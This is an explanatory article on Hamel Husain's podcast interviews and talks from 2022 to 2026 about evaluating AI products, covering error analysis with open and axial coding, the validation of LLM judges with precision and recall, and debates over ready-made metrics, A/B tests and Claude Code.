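# Hamel Husain's podcast interviews and talks on evals and the reliability of AI products

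## Husain's background and early interviews, 2022 to 2024

Hamel Husain is a machine learning engineer, consultant and teacher who gives interviews and talks on how to make AI products reliable. These products run on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and writing assistants, which can answer the same request well one day and badly the next. He advises reading records of what the product did, noting the failures, and writing tests for them. In several of these appearances he speaks alongside Shreya Shankar of UC Berkeley, with whom he teaches a course on the subject. Husain reports in *Hamel Husain's Blog* that the course had enrolled more than 5,000 students by late 2026.

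An eval, short for evaluation, is a systematic measurement of whether an AI system does what its makers want. Teams base evals on traces, which are full logs of individual interactions with the product, including the instructions to the model, the user's messages, any calls to other software and the replies. Teams without evals usually rely on a vibe check, where someone tries the product and sees whether it feels right. Some failures, such as a rude tone, are too fuzzy for ordinary code to detect. A team can prompt a second language model, called an LLM judge, to decide whether the first model's output shows such a failure.

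An eval in this sense tests one product, while a benchmark tests a model in general on a fixed set of problems. A high benchmark score only loosely predicts how well the model will work in a particular product. Bryan Bischof, who worked at the data company Hex, said in AI Engineer's *What We Learned From A Year of Building With LLMs* (2024) that a model scoring 87% on a test of database queries would not automate 87% of a company's data requests. Husain made a similar complaint in Raza Habib's *Why Your AI Product Needs Evals with Hamel Husain*, an episode of the podcast High Agency. He said benchmarks were close to saturated and sometimes did not translate to a specific domain. Habib, whose company Humanloop sold software for running evals, thought it was still fairly easy to find out whether a model suits one use, but said the question of whether it is smarter in general might not have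 a definite answer.

### Before language models

Husain had worked with data for well over a decade before these interviews. His early consulting clients included Crocs, restaurants and Las Vegas casinos. He later worked at DataRobot, which sells automated machine learning, and at Airbnb. According to TWIML's *Exploring the FastAI Tooling Ecosystem with Hamel Husain*, when he arrived in Silicon Valley he found its machine learning tools less advanced than he had assumed, and he helped build parts of Bighead, Airbnb's internal machine learning platform.

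Husain led a project called CodeSearchNet at GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. He explained it in *Hamel Husain*, a Weights & Biases interview from his time at GitHub. GitHub's search matched keywords, so programmers had to know roughly what the code said to find it, and Husain's team wanted search by meaning. They needed examples of plain language paired with code, so they collected a large set of functions with their docstrings, the comments in which programmers document what a function does. They then built a benchmark that tested whether a system could find a function from its docstring. Because people don't search by typing docstrings, the team added real queries from the search engine Bing, though Husain conceded that even those were an imperfect stand-in for what GitHub's users wanted. Years later, he lectured on this gap between benchmark and product. GitHub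 paused the project partway and released the data for others to use. Husain has since called the project a precursor to Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant.

By July 2022 Husain was head of data science at Outerbounds, a maker of machine learning infrastructure, and appeared on Hugo Bowne-Anderson's podcast Vanishing Gradients. The episode, *AutoML, Literate Programming, and Data Tooling Cargo Cults* (2022), covered which parts of machine learning people should automate. AutoML is software that automates as much as possible of building a predictive model. Husain had said in the Weights & Biases interview that it should try many algorithms and data transformations and rank the results, because that gives a data scientist a strong baseline and a quick picture of the data. The data scientist may then discard every model it produced. He did not expect AutoML to replace data scientists, and he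 thought less of products that hide the steps and return only the winning model. People also have to prepare the data and choose what to predict before the software starts.

The episode notes use the phrase "cargo cults" from the title without defining it. It usually means copying the outward form of a practice without the part that makes it work. Husain described something very like this to Habib in 2024, without using the term. Clients would send him a ten-page PDF of their architecture and tools and ask what to improve, though they had never looked at their data and did not know what was broken. Others heard his advice on evals and first asked which tool to buy.

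The episode's remaining theme was literate programming, the practice of writing code, documentation and tests together in one document. Husain worked for years on nbdev, a tool for doing this in Python, and told Habib that it let him write software ten times faster. He also thought the explanations written alongside the code made an excellent prompt for an AI model. In January 2026, however, he published a post titled "Why I Stopped Using nbdev".

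### The arrival of software engineers

By November 2023 Husain had founded a consultancy, Parlance Labs. Its clients included the software companies Honeycomb and Rechat, according to the event page for Vanishing Gradients' *Deploying LLMs in Production*. That month he joined Shankar and Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, on the Vanishing Gradients panel *LLMs, OpenAI, and the Existential Crisis for Machine Learning Engineering* (2023). The crisis was about what work would be left for people who trained models for a living if anyone could rent a capable one from OpenAI. The panel also discussed whether language models would replace older methods such as XGBoost, a standard technique for making predictions from tables of data, and what teams gave up by choosing closed models over open ones.

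Husain gave his clearest answer in his conversation with Habib the following year. He said that most people building with language models were software engineers with no background in machine learning, and he was glad of it because that was why the field had taken off. But they lacked a habit that machine learning engineers had learned on the job, which was looking through the data for errors. He said universities hardly taught it, and the only place he could name that did was Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, where entrants who skip it lose. Software engineers were used to automating everything, he said, and they skipped this step because opening a spreadsheet and reading logs felt like clerical work. His account implies that much of what machine learning engineers knew was still useful. Husain added that people like him now had to learn to build applications as well, but Shawn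 Wang, the other guest, objected that nobody can learn everything.

### The March 2024 essay

Husain (2024) described the method in the essay *Your AI Product Needs Evals*, the basis for his talks that year. The essay adapts a Vanishing Gradients conversation with Emil Sedgh, the lead AI engineer at Rechat, which makes software for real estate agents. Rechat's assistant, Lucy, found listings or created contacts on request. Rewording Lucy's instructions improved it quickly at first, but then progress stalled. Each fix caused a new fault somewhere else, the prompts grew long and unwieldy, and the team had little beyond vibe checks to tell how well Lucy worked.

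The fix began with small tests of a kind programmers already write. Husain divided Lucy into features and each feature into scenarios. The listing finder had three scenarios: one listing matches the request, several match, or none does. An assertion, a line of code that fails when a stated condition is false, then checked how many listings came back. The count didn't show whether they were the right listings, and Husain called the example oversimplified. Another test applied to every feature and searched Lucy's messages for UUIDs, long database identifiers that customers should never see. Rechat built up hundreds of these tests and added more as new failures turned up.

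Husain told Habib that when the work began, Lucy was on trial with only a couple of agencies, so it had few users to supply test inputs. Rechat had a language model write them instead. One prompt asked for 50 different instructions that an agent might give an assistant to create a contact, each with a second instruction to look that contact up. In one pair, the agent adds Emily Johnson with her phone number, email address and company, then asks for her phone number. The system carried out both steps, and if the database returned anything other than one contact, either the creation or the search had gone wrong. Husain spent a long time making the invented agents realistic. For instance, they had to ask about real addresses at least most of the time.

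Husain did not expect tests of an AI product to pass every time, as ordinary software tests are supposed to. "Your pass rate is a product decision," he wrote, and it depends on which failures a company will tolerate. He saw some failures as a good sign, since a test that the model struggles with points to something worth fixing.

Husain then read, at a minimum, the traces from all the test cases and from real users, relying more on sampling as time went on. He marked each trace good or bad because finer scores were a burden to manage. To make this easier, he built a viewer that showed the trace and links to the customer database on one screen, which he estimated takes less than a day. In a footnote he suggested reading logs until you feel you are learning nothing new. That rule leaves the sample size to the reviewer's judgement, and the reviewer can easily miss a rare failure in the unread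 traces.

For failures that assertions could not catch, the essay described how to build an LLM judge that a team could trust. On another project, Husain sent a colleague, Phillip, a spreadsheet every few days with 25 to 50 outputs, each with the judge's verdict and reasons. Phillip added his own verdicts and reasons, and Husain revised the judge's prompt until its verdicts matched Phillip's often enough. The essay now includes a warning about relying on agreement, which worked for Husain because about half the outputs in that set were failures. If only 5% of outputs are failures, a judge that passes everything agrees with the human 95% of the time but catches no failures. Husain therefore recommends separately measuring precision, the share of reported failures that are real, and recall, the share of real failures that the judge reports.

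The essay shows a dashboard of one error before and after the team dealt with it, and reports that Rechat fixed many other faults by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on selected examples. It is unclear how much all this helped Lucy, because the essay does not give an overall figure for Lucy's quality or compare the team with one that worked differently.

### The AI engineer and the missing skill

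In June 2024 Husain made two appearances with co-authors of a long report on a year of building with language models, which includes Yan, Bischof and colleagues' *What We Learned from a Year of Building with LLMs (Part II)* (2024). One was a three-hour Vanishing Gradients livestream, which Bowne-Anderson released as two podcast episodes. The other was the conference keynote in which Bischof spoke about benchmarks and Husain spoke about the job title "AI engineer". Bowne-Anderson's *42 Lessons in AI* reproduces a post in which Husain introduced a clip from the livestream and called the job title harmful in most cases he had seen.

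Husain was gentler in his keynote. He said he loved the term and credited Wang, better known as swyx, with popularising it. But he objected to a well-known diagram of the job, which listed chains, agents, tooling and infrastructure and left out evals and data. He said people had taken the diagram literally. With modern tools and vibe checks, they could get a first version running faster than ever, but then they got stuck because they couldn't tell whether a change had improved the product. Companies also expected whoever held the title to fix anything that went wrong with the AI. Husain compared this with the data scientist of a decade earlier, a supposed all-rounder whose job the industry eventually split into several.

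Husain also advised companies to hire application developers first, then people to build the systems that capture data, and a machine learning engineer only once there is data to work on. He told the AI Engineer audience that existing engineers could become good at evals in four to six weeks of deliberate practice. That figure came from his consulting with Jason Liu, who put their joint experience at about twenty companies. Neither said how they had measured the improvement, so the figure is best read as a practitioner's estimate.

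### The conversation with Wang

Husain and Wang, who hosts the podcast Latent Space, appeared together on High Agency as Habib's guests. The recording dates from about September 2024, since Wang describes OpenAI's o1-preview model as brand new. Husain briefly described error analysis, which he later taught as a fixed procedure. He suggested reading the data, sorting the errors into kinds, and thinking of a test for each. He recommended starting with plain assertions and using judges only for what assertions can't check.

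Habib raised the doubt he heard most about using models as judges, that checking one unreliable model with another leads to an endless regress. Husain replied that a human domain expert ends the regress by grading the same outputs and writing critiques of the judge. The team repeats this until the expert and the judge agree. He thought three or four rounds and a few hundred examples were usually enough. He said the expert also came to agree more with the judge, after seeing how hard the task was and that the judge's verdicts were reasonable. Husain welcomed this, but it means that rising agreement does not by itself prove that the judge has improved.

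Wang's experience was much worse. He produced a daily newsletter written almost entirely by AI and graded it himself. After nine months, he had just got the first issue with the top stories he would have chosen. Habib suspected that the task was too large for a single eval and advised breaking it into small independent checks. Husain agreed that his own projects were more contained. He tried to talk clients out of adding a general chatbot to their software, partly because a chatbot that can be asked anything is hard to evaluate. Wang still wanted one because he had been unable to find the setting he needed in Zoom.

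At the end of the conversation, Husain said many clients told him they had followed his advice, then showed him off-the-shelf scores for conciseness or helpfulness that had little to do with their product. Habib said prospective customers often asked whether Humanloop came with a library of ready-made evals, and did not like hearing that it didn't. When Wang asked why he could not at least give them a decent starting point, Habib said he did offer examples, but customers still disliked how much work was left to them. Husain called ready-made evals a "comfort blanket" because people ticked the boxes and never looked at their data.

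## How Husain taught error analysis on air in 2025

In 2025 Husain turned the advice he had given Habib into a fixed procedure and began demonstrating it to audiences. In the February episode of Vanishing Gradients, *Your AI application is broken. Here's what to do about it* (2025), he urged teams with a failing product to look at their data before building evals or dashboards. He argued that a spreadsheet of errors could reveal the problems faster than an elaborate dashboard. He returned to the podcast in June to discuss an essay he had published in March. The topics listed for that episode include how to decide between adding another eval and simply fixing an obvious fault.

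In *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, Husain (2025) favoured having teams read their own product's conversations and base their measures on them, rather than begin with stock measures such as hallucination or toxicity. This was partly because he had seen teams celebrate a 10% rise in a helpfulness score while their users still struggled with basic tasks.

His main example was Nurture Boss, whose AI assistant answers tenants and prospective tenants on behalf of apartment managers. The founder, Jacob, and his team built a viewer with space for notes beside each conversation. After dozens of conversations, they saw that the assistant failed 66% of the time when people gave dates in words, such as by asking for a tour two weeks from now. They sorted these failures, wrote tests for them, and raised the success rate from 33% to 95%. Husain does not say how many conversations either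 figure is based on, or whether the 95% comes from new conversations or from the tests the team had been using to make improvements. The gain is large, but he has no comparison team that did not read its conversations, and such a team might have found a fault this common some other way.

### Open coding

Husain and Shankar gave the fullest demonstration in September 2025, in the Lenny's Podcast episode *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders*. They took the host, Lenny Rachitsky, through anonymised traces from Nurture Boss, beginning with open coding, in which a person reads each trace and writes a free-form note about what went wrong.

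The first trace Husain opened shows a customer asking for a one-bedroom apartment with a study. The assistant looks up the customer and the vacancies, then replies that it has several one-bedrooms but none listed with a study. When the customer asks to hear about one later, it says it has no specific information and wishes them well. Husain said many people would pass this trace because the assistant had looked and reported what it found. But the product is supposed to help managers win tenants, and the assistant had let a prospective tenant leave. He wrote that it should have handed the customer to a person.

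Another customer split a thought across several text messages, and the assistant couldn't follow the fragments. Husain treated that as a technical problem with the text channel. In a third trace, the assistant offered a virtual tour that did not exist. In the last trace, someone asked about discounts, then about first-floor apartments, then for a repair, and the assistant transferred the call without warning.

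Husain notes only the first thing wrong in a trace and moves on. Vo (2025), in *Hamel Husain's Guide to Debugging AI Products & Writing Evals*, explains that an early mistake may account for several later ones, and she treats the rule as a way to set priorities, not as a diagnosis. The rule keeps the reading quick but undercounts faults that tend to come late in a conversation, such as a bad transfer after a muddled booking. The notes can be informal, though Husain warned against writing only that a trace was "janky", as he had just done. Shankar pointed out that neither a model nor a person could sort such a note later.

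Husain and Shankar recommended reading at least 100 traces. Husain admitted there was nothing magic about the number, which he gives people so that the job seems finite. The real rule, from his 2024 essay, is still to stop when you learn nothing new from more traces. Shankar called this point theoretical saturation, a term from qualitative research. She said some people need only 40 or 60 traces, or even 15.

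If a fault affects 3% of conversations, a random sample of 100 will include at least one case about 95% of the time. If it affects 1%, the sample will miss it 37% of the time, and the person reviewing the conversations will feel just as sure that they have read enough.

Husain also wants one person, whom he calls a "benevolent dictator", to make the judgments. He said committees make the work so burdensome that teams may never do it, and that small and medium-sized companies especially can appoint one person whose taste they trust. That person should know the field, so Nurture Boss needs someone who understands leasing. Often it is the product manager. This advice is in some tension with his March essay, where he praised teams for reconciling people's conflicting standards instead of imposing one. A single reader is quicker and probably more consistent. But if that reader is wrong about what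 tenants want, the rest of the procedure won't reveal the mistake, because the team then checks its LLM judges against the same reader's labels.

### Axial coding and counting

Many of the notes from reading 100 traces describe the same fault in different words. Axial coding groups the notes into named kinds of failure. Husain used Anthropic's model Claude to help with this step. He exported the notes to a file, gave it to Claude and asked for five or six categories. His prompt used the terms "open codes" and "axial codes" because models have already learned them from social science.

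Claude proposed the categories of capability limitations, misrepresentation, process and protocol violations, human handoff issues and communication quality. Husain liked only some of them, and found "capability limitations" too broad to act on. His own list had tour scheduling and rescheduling, handoff or transfer to a person, badly formatted output, conversational flow, and follow-ups the assistant promised but didn't make. He then used a spreadsheet formula that called Google's Gemini to assign each note to one of his categories. Shankar adds a "none of the above" option, so the notes that fit no category show her where the list is incomplete.

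A pivot table, the spreadsheet feature that counts rows by category, then gave the totals, including 17 conversational-flow problems. Husain said he would probably prioritize these and the handoffs, but that a less common fault could still come first if it was bad enough.

The ranking also depends on how the categories are defined. "Conversational flow" covered both garbled text messages and, in the March essay, missing context. If the two were counted separately, each would rank lower. In that essay Husain reported that conversation flow, handoffs and rescheduling together made up over 60% of all the problems his team had found. Nurture Boss can use that figure to decide where to spend its time, but not to estimate how often the assistant fails, because it is a share of problems, not of conversations.

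### Deciding what needs a judge

Some failures don't need an eval. If the assistant formats its replies badly because nobody told it which format to use, Husain would just add the instruction. A team worried about the fault coming back can check the format with ordinary code, which is cheaper than an LLM judge. Rachitsky suggested that code could also test the assistant on virtual tours, by asking it whether the building offers one and comparing the answer with the truth, and Shankar agreed.

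She reserves judges for failures that persist even though the prompt already describes the right behaviour, and she usually ends up with four to seven judges per product. Husain chose handoffs for the demonstration because deciding when a customer needs a person takes judgement and he could not see an obvious fix.

His judge checked for this one failure and returned true or false. The prompt listed the situations that call for a handoff, including a customer whose request for a person is ignored, a sensitive problem with a resident, missing data, and a request for a same-day tour. Shankar said the judge has only one narrow question to answer, though people often assume its job must be as hard as the assistant's. Husain rejected scores from one to five as a way of avoiding a decision, and said nobody knows what the difference between 3.2 and 3.7 means. In the March essay, he had responded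 to the complaint that pass or fail loses nuance by asking reviewers to write a critique with each verdict. He reported that adding these critiques to a judge's prompt as examples often raised its agreement with people by 15 to 20%.

### Checking the judge against a person

Husain then compared the judge's answers with his own. He told product managers to ask for more detail whenever someone reports only how often a judge agrees with a human, which matches the warning now attached to his 2024 essay. He was less strict in the March essay, where he cited agreement above 90%, reached after three rounds of revision, as a reason to trust a judge at Honeycomb.

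Suppose a person reads 100 traces and finds 10 bad handoffs. A judge that passes everything agrees with the person on 90 traces and catches none of the failures. Now suppose a better judge reports 12 failures, 8 of them real:

| | Judge reports a failure | Judge passes the trace |
|---|---:|---:|
| Person found a failure | 8 | 2 |
| Person passed the trace | 4 | 86 |

The two agree on 94 traces, only four more than before. Precision is 8 out of 12, or 67%, so a third of the judge's alarms are false. Recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Shankar told teams to look at the two kinds of disagreement separately and keep clarifying the prompt until both are small.

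In another demonstration that month, Husain recommended measuring a judge by its true positive and true negative rates (Yang, 2025, *AI Evaluations Crash Course in 50 Minutes (Real Example)*). If a failure counts as a positive, the true positive rate is the same as recall. The true negative rate is the share of good traces that the judge passes, here 86 out of 90, or 96%. Because good traces are so common, a judge can have a high true negative rate and still raise many false alarms.

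A team can also use these rates to correct the judge's totals, which Shankar said the course teaches. A standard correction subtracts the false alarm rate from the share of traces the judge flags, then divides by recall minus the false alarm rate. If the example judge flagged 20% of next week's traces, the estimated failure rate would be (0.20 − 0.044) / (0.80 − 0.044), or about 21%. But with only 10 real failures in the labelled set, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 49% to 94%. A team that wants to rely on such a judge needs to label more failures, and Husain said people might have to go back and read more traces.

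He also said to split the labelled data, so that nobody tests a judge on the traces used to write its prompt. He reused his labels from the first reading, which record only the first fault in each trace, and did not discuss the problem this causes. If a trace contains a garbled text message and then a bad handoff, it has no handoff label, so a judge that correctly reports the bad handoff will look wrong until someone rereads the trace.

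### Repeat demonstrations

Husain covered much the same material on several other shows that autumn. Yang's episode also includes advice to keep labelling traces from time to time after the judge is running. In Product Talk's *Debugging AI Products*, Husain and the host, Teresa Torres, discussed data leakage, in which a model gets information in training or testing that it would not have in real use, and overfitting, in which a team tunes its evals so closely to known cases that they stop working on new ones. They advised always including broken cases in the automatic tests that run with each code change, which fits Husain's 2024 view that some failures are a good sign.

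On How I AI, Husain showed Vo a message from a real customer: "Hello there, what's up to four month rent?" A team writing its own test questions would probably never produce that, and Husain said invented examples often fail to match how messy real use is. In March he had been more enthusiastic about invented examples, though mainly for teams with few or no users. He also showed Vo a transition matrix, a grid for agents that work in several steps. It counts the failures that occur between one step and another, such as writing a database query and running it, so a team can see where to look.

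### The case against automating the first reading

Husain let models sort the notes and help write the judge's prompt, but not do the open coding. Shankar explained why during the Lenny's Podcast demonstration. When people ask a model to find the errors in a trace, she said, it usually replies that the trace looks good because it lacks the context to spot them. She would bet money that ChatGPT would approve of the offer of a virtual tour, which Husain knew didn't exist. Rachitsky asked whether an agent with the right context might eventually do the job. Shankar first said no, then limited her answer to writing free-form notes "right now". Husain agreed that people shouldn't automate this step too much.

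They did not run the trace through a model to settle the bet. If a team gave the model a list of each building's services, it would have a fair chance of spotting a tour that doesn't exist. The apartment with the study is a harder case because the assistant may have said nothing false. The objection depends on a view of what the product is for, and someone has to form that view before anyone can give it to a model.

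Husain supported the argument by showing one of Shankar's papers on screen. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool called EvalGen. GPT-4 suggested criteria for good output and wrote checks for each one, as code or as judge prompts. The user meanwhile marked a sample of outputs good or bad, and the tool kept the checks that best matched those marks.

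Nine practitioners, recruited through Twitter, tried it for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud. They started with 100 tweets and a prompt telling GPT-3.5-Turbo to extract up to three well-known people or other entities from each, leaving out hashtags. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two participants had wanted every extracted entity to be a proper noun, then decided that most would do. Others had to work out whether a ban on hashtags meant dropping the company Nike when a tweet mentioned "#Nike", or just dropping the symbol. People need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading, which the researchers named criteria drift.

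This supports Husain's advice to read before writing tests. One participant said the tool should force everyone to look at 20 examples first. But the researchers did not ask a model to write open codes, or compare a model's notes with a person's. Eight of the nine participants liked the criteria that GPT-4 suggested, and one said they cured writer's block. Those eight included all five people whose standards drifted. So people can welcome a model's suggestions and later care about things the suggestions left out.

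The researchers also compared EvalGen with a fully automatic tool on two other tasks. For product descriptions, they chose EvalGen's criteria themselves, and it caught 73% of the bad outputs with four checks. The automatic tool caught 49% with nine checks, at the same rate of false alarms. For summaries of medical calls, both tools caught 33%, so human choice of criteria mainly reduced the number of checks, from five to three.

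Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small, that all the participants had experience with language models, and that nobody had time for many rounds. Participants also worked mostly on a task that wasn't their own, and a leasing expert might bring firmer standards to leasing conversations. The researchers doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, since people kept adapting them to whatever the model produced, but they did not test this. Their conclusion that nobody can fully fix the criteria in advance is plausible, though nine short sessions are weak evidence for calling it "impossible". The models they used are also old now. Yang (2026), in *How to Build Better AI Evals with Claude Code in 5 Steps*, reports that by August 2026 Husain and Shankar were offering a free "Error Discovery" skill for the coding agent Claude Code.

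Husain had seen drift in his own work. Phillip Carter, who graded outputs for Husain at Honeycomb, said that seeing the model's reasoning laid out had shown him he was inconsistent on certain edge cases. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) builds on the finding with Attune, a scoring tool that derives its criteria from outputs. The paper adds that criteria found this way are not enough for scoring, because the rules must also separate one score from another and cover every input.

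Drift also makes it harder to check judges. If a person's standards have changed since the first labels, some of the judge's apparent mistakes are only disagreements with the person's old standards. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) addresses a similar problem in a study where scientists rated AI-generated research ideas in two rounds. The study included control ideas in both rounds, then subtracted each scientist's change on the controls from that scientist's later ratings. A product team could similarly add a few old traces to each new batch and check whether its expert still gives them the same verdict.

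## Disputes in 2025 over whether AI products need evals

While Husain and Shankar were teaching people to write evals, developers on X were arguing about whether anyone needed them. Rachitsky, who had been drawn into the argument, raised it on Lenny's Podcast after the demonstration. Shankar thought the two sides mostly agreed, but that some people used "evals" to mean only automated tests and others only data analysis. She also thought that many opponents had built an LLM judge, found out too late that its verdicts didn't match their own, and turned against evals in general. She sympathised, and said she was also against judges that score on a scale.

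### Ready-made metrics

Husain mainly criticized the scores that come with monitoring tools. A team can switch on a score for hallucination, helpfulness or conciseness without first deciding what its product should do. In o11ycast's *Ep. #79, AI and Otel*, recorded in February 2025, he said that these scores mostly add noise and often don't track the problems a team should fix first. Austin Parker, who had worked on software monitoring for about ten years, had seen the same thing with Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Companies installed the dashboard that came with it and assumed they were finished.

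Phillip Carter of Honeycomb described what his team had done instead for Query Assistant, which turns a plain-English question into a database query. The team first checked whether each query would run, then grouped the failures by question, error and output. Carter said he could see the main kinds of failure within about three minutes. In one common failure, the query counted distinct values across two columns, but Honeycomb allows only one. The team wrote code that kept only the first column that didn't contain text. They also logged each repair to see whether the fault became common enough to justify changing the prompt. A helpfulness score might have dropped on those queries, but it would not have shown that the extra column was the cause.

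Carter's measure was quite generic, since any product that writes queries could use it. It worked because a query that won't run is clearly a failure, and because the team looked at the examples behind the number. But as Husain pointed out, a query can run and still answer the question poorly.

Husain made the same case on *Chain of Thought*, a podcast from Galileo, which sells evaluation software. In the episode, *Mindset Over Metrics*, the host discusses Husain's March essay and Husain gives his student count as 700, which had passed 2,000 by the Lenny's Podcast episode, so it dates from between March and September 2025. As he had to Habib, Husain complained that ready-made scores let teams tick a box without looking at what is failing. Atin Sanyal, Galileo's co-founder and chief technology officer, largely agreed. He said machine learning teams had long made the same mistake by judging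 a model on a single test score, which was sometimes necessary but never sufficient. He advised developers to list the risks in their own product and write evals for those.

Husain also said on Chain of Thought that six months earlier, almost all of his consulting business came from confusion over such dashboards. He therefore saw many of these cases first-hand, but teams whose dashboards worked had no reason to hire him. He gave no figures for how often ready-made scores agree with real failures.

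Husain's tone varied from one show to another. The notes for episode 60 of Vanishing Gradients, "10 Things I Hate About AI Evals", call hallucination scores "a waste of time". The notes link to his Lenny's Podcast interview of 25 September and advertise a course starting on 6 October, which dates the episode to late September or early October 2025. In the Lenny's Podcast interview, Husain said that generic scores don't work, but also called them "a good first stab" that might at least get people to look at their data.

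Given this concession, a team could reasonably use an easily computed score to choose which traces to read. Suppose it reads the 50 traces with the worst hallucination scores and 50 chosen at random. If it finds 20 failures in the first group and 5 in the second, the score is worth keeping as a guide, though someone still has to work out what went wrong. If it finds 5 in each, the score is probably useless for that product. This check would take about an afternoon and would settle the question better than a general argument for or against such scores.

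### Claude Code and the meaning of "eval"

Opponents of evals often pointed to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Rachitsky recalled one of its lead engineers saying on a podcast that the team did no evals and went by vibes. He may have had another interview in mind, but the closest remark concerns only one design decision, how the agent should find relevant code. In Latent Space's *Claude Code*, from May 2025, Boris Cherny said that letting the agent search the files repeatedly had worked better than looking things up in a prepared index. When Wang asked which benchmark showed this, Cherny said it was mostly vibes, along with some internal benchmarks.

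Shankar gave two reasons why the Claude Code example did not show that teams could do without evals. First, Claude Code runs on models that Anthropic had already tested on many coding benchmarks. Second, she guessed that the team tracked how people used the product and that staff sent anything odd to a developer to investigate, which she counted as informal error analysis. She said she did not know what the team did but would bet money on that guess.

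Husain answered that coding agents are unusual because their developers are expert users who work with the product all day and can tell good code from bad, so they need less data and less outside feedback. He thought people had generalised from coding agents because these were the first AI products to spread widely. Shankar added that doctors, for example, will not put up with bad advice from an unfinished product to find its faults.

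Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published in January 2026, partly supports each side. It says Claude Code began with quick changes based on feedback from employees and other users. The team added evals later, first for narrow matters such as concision and file edits, then for harder ones such as over-engineering.

Whether that early period counts as "no evals" depends on the definition. Anthropic defines an eval as a test that gives an AI an input and applies grading logic to the output. Shankar defined it as any systematic measurement of quality, and in practice she stretched this to include following up colleagues' complaints. By her definition, nearly every team that keeps its customers is doing evals, so hardly any successful product could count as evidence against the claim that products need them. The claim also doesn't help a team decide whether to spend a week labelling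 traces.

Husain's version is easier to test. He predicts that the makers of a coding agent can skip steps that the makers of a leasing assistant can't. He would be wrong if several leasing products did well for years while their makers relied only on complaints and intuition.

Claude Code's later history shows that companies with evals still need user complaints. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that several changes had made the product worse for a period. One change, an instruction to write less, hurt coding quality, and the company withdrew it after four days. At first, neither Anthropic's own use of the product nor its evals reproduced the faults that users were reporting.

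By July the Claude Code team was writing evals for behaviour that users complained about, in addition to large suites that measure coding ability. Cat Wu, a member of the team, told Willison (2026) in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* that users disliked being told to go to sleep, or being asked whether Claude should continue when it had finished two parts out of five. Wu still did not claim complete confidence that a change to Claude Code's instructions would improve the product.

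### A/B tests and using your own product

An A/B test gives two groups of users different versions of a product and compares the results. Rachitsky asked why a company that constantly runs such tests on the numbers it cares about should also test every small feature. Shankar replied that an A/B test is a kind of eval, because it needs some measure of success. Husain thought the dispute came from treating evals as something new, when evals and A/B tests were both part of the ordinary data science any product needs. Anthropic does not draw a firm line between them either, since its January post lists A/B tests as something to combine with evals but also includes them in a table of grading methods.

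The labels don't help a team decide which to use. Shankar made the more practical point that many teams run A/B tests too early, on problems they have only imagined. Once they read their traces, they find different problems, such as Nurture Boss's trouble with split-up text messages.

A/B tests also need a lot of users. Suppose 10% of a leasing assistant's customers book a tour and the company wants to detect a rise to 11%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, it needs about 14,700 customers in each group. A small company may never have that many, but it can read 100 traces within a week.

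A person reading traces can misjudge what customers want. Husain told Lenny's Podcast about a client whose product wrote recruiting emails. The client was proud of one that began "Given your background" because the name, the link and the other details were all correct. Husain hated it and said he deletes messages that start that way. He may well be right that the opening sounds generic, but he is one reader, and an A/B test could show whether candidates reply more often to a different opening.

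The client's pride in that email also illustrates Husain's doubt about dogfooding, or using your own product to find its faults. He called it "a dangerous one" because many teams say they do it but few use the product intensely enough to learn what they need. Anthropic's practice is the best case for dogfooding. Wu told Willison that Anthropic gives new Claude Code features to its employees first and releases a feature to the public only if enough of them keep using it. This gives the team a usage target, though it works partly because so many of the employees resemble the customers.

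On the Chain of Thought podcast, Husain said one of the most common failures he saw was leaving evals to developers when the product wasn't for developers. He recommended building an internal version of the product, connected to the real data and tools, in which an expert in the field, such as a lawyer, can edit the prompt and see the effect immediately. Sanyal said this gets difficult when a product runs many prompts in sequence across several systems. Husain agreed, and suggested letting the expert edit only the parts where their changes would be most valuable.

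### Critics who build AI products

Aishwarya Naresh Reganti and Kiriti Badam, who have also appeared on Lenny's Podcast, are less enthusiastic about evals. According to *Eval Theatre*, a blog post on product management by Steve (2026), they have together shipped more than fifty AI products for companies. Steve reports that Badam sees the choice between evals and monitoring the live product as a false one. Badam worries that it is very hard to build a test set that covers everything customers will do.

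Husain's method partly meets this objection because he starts from real conversations. But the problem returns once a team turns those conversations into a fixed set of tests, since customers can later start asking about something new. Shankar runs her judges on new samples every week, which helps with known failures. But a judge that only checks handoffs won't detect a new kind of billing mistake, so somebody still has to read the new conversations.

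Steve himself objects to evals that nobody acts on. In the post's example, a team's score rises from 0.71 to 0.74, but no one on the team can interpret it, and a fall would not have changed their plans. Steve suggests reintroducing a fault the team has already fixed into a test copy of the product to see whether the score changes. He also recommends that teams check the judge against human labels, ask whether a domain expert helped design the evals, and try to name the last decision an eval result changed.

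The best example in the post comes from Torres, who built an AI coach for people learning to interview customers. The coach kept suggesting questions that were too general, such as one about a typical morning routine. Torres knew that words like "usually" and "typically" nearly always indicate such questions, so a short piece of code, rather than an LLM judge, was enough to catch almost everything a human reviewer did. According to Steve, Husain said that an engineer without her expertise would have built a slower and less reliable judge.

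Steve thinks eval suites that change nothing are very common, but he bases this on a summer of reading and doesn't count them. Husain would probably agree with most of the criticism, since he had told Rachitsky that the aim was to fix the product and that a beautiful set of evals was worth nothing in itself. But this reply, like Shankar's remark about people who did evals badly, doesn't account for how hard evals may be to do well. If many teams try them and most do them badly, that difficulty is a drawback of the practice, and a team deciding whether to adopt it should consider how such efforts usually turn out as well as how they go when Husain or Shankar is in charge.

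### How long evals take

Shankar told Lenny's Podcast that she usually spends three or four days on the first rounds of error analysis, including labelling traces and building a few judges. After that she needs about 30 minutes a week, though she often spends longer because she enjoys it. Husain had given a far higher figure by early July, in a published list of answers to students' questions, where he wrote that he and Shankar had spent 60–80% of their projects' development time on error analysis and evaluation (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*).

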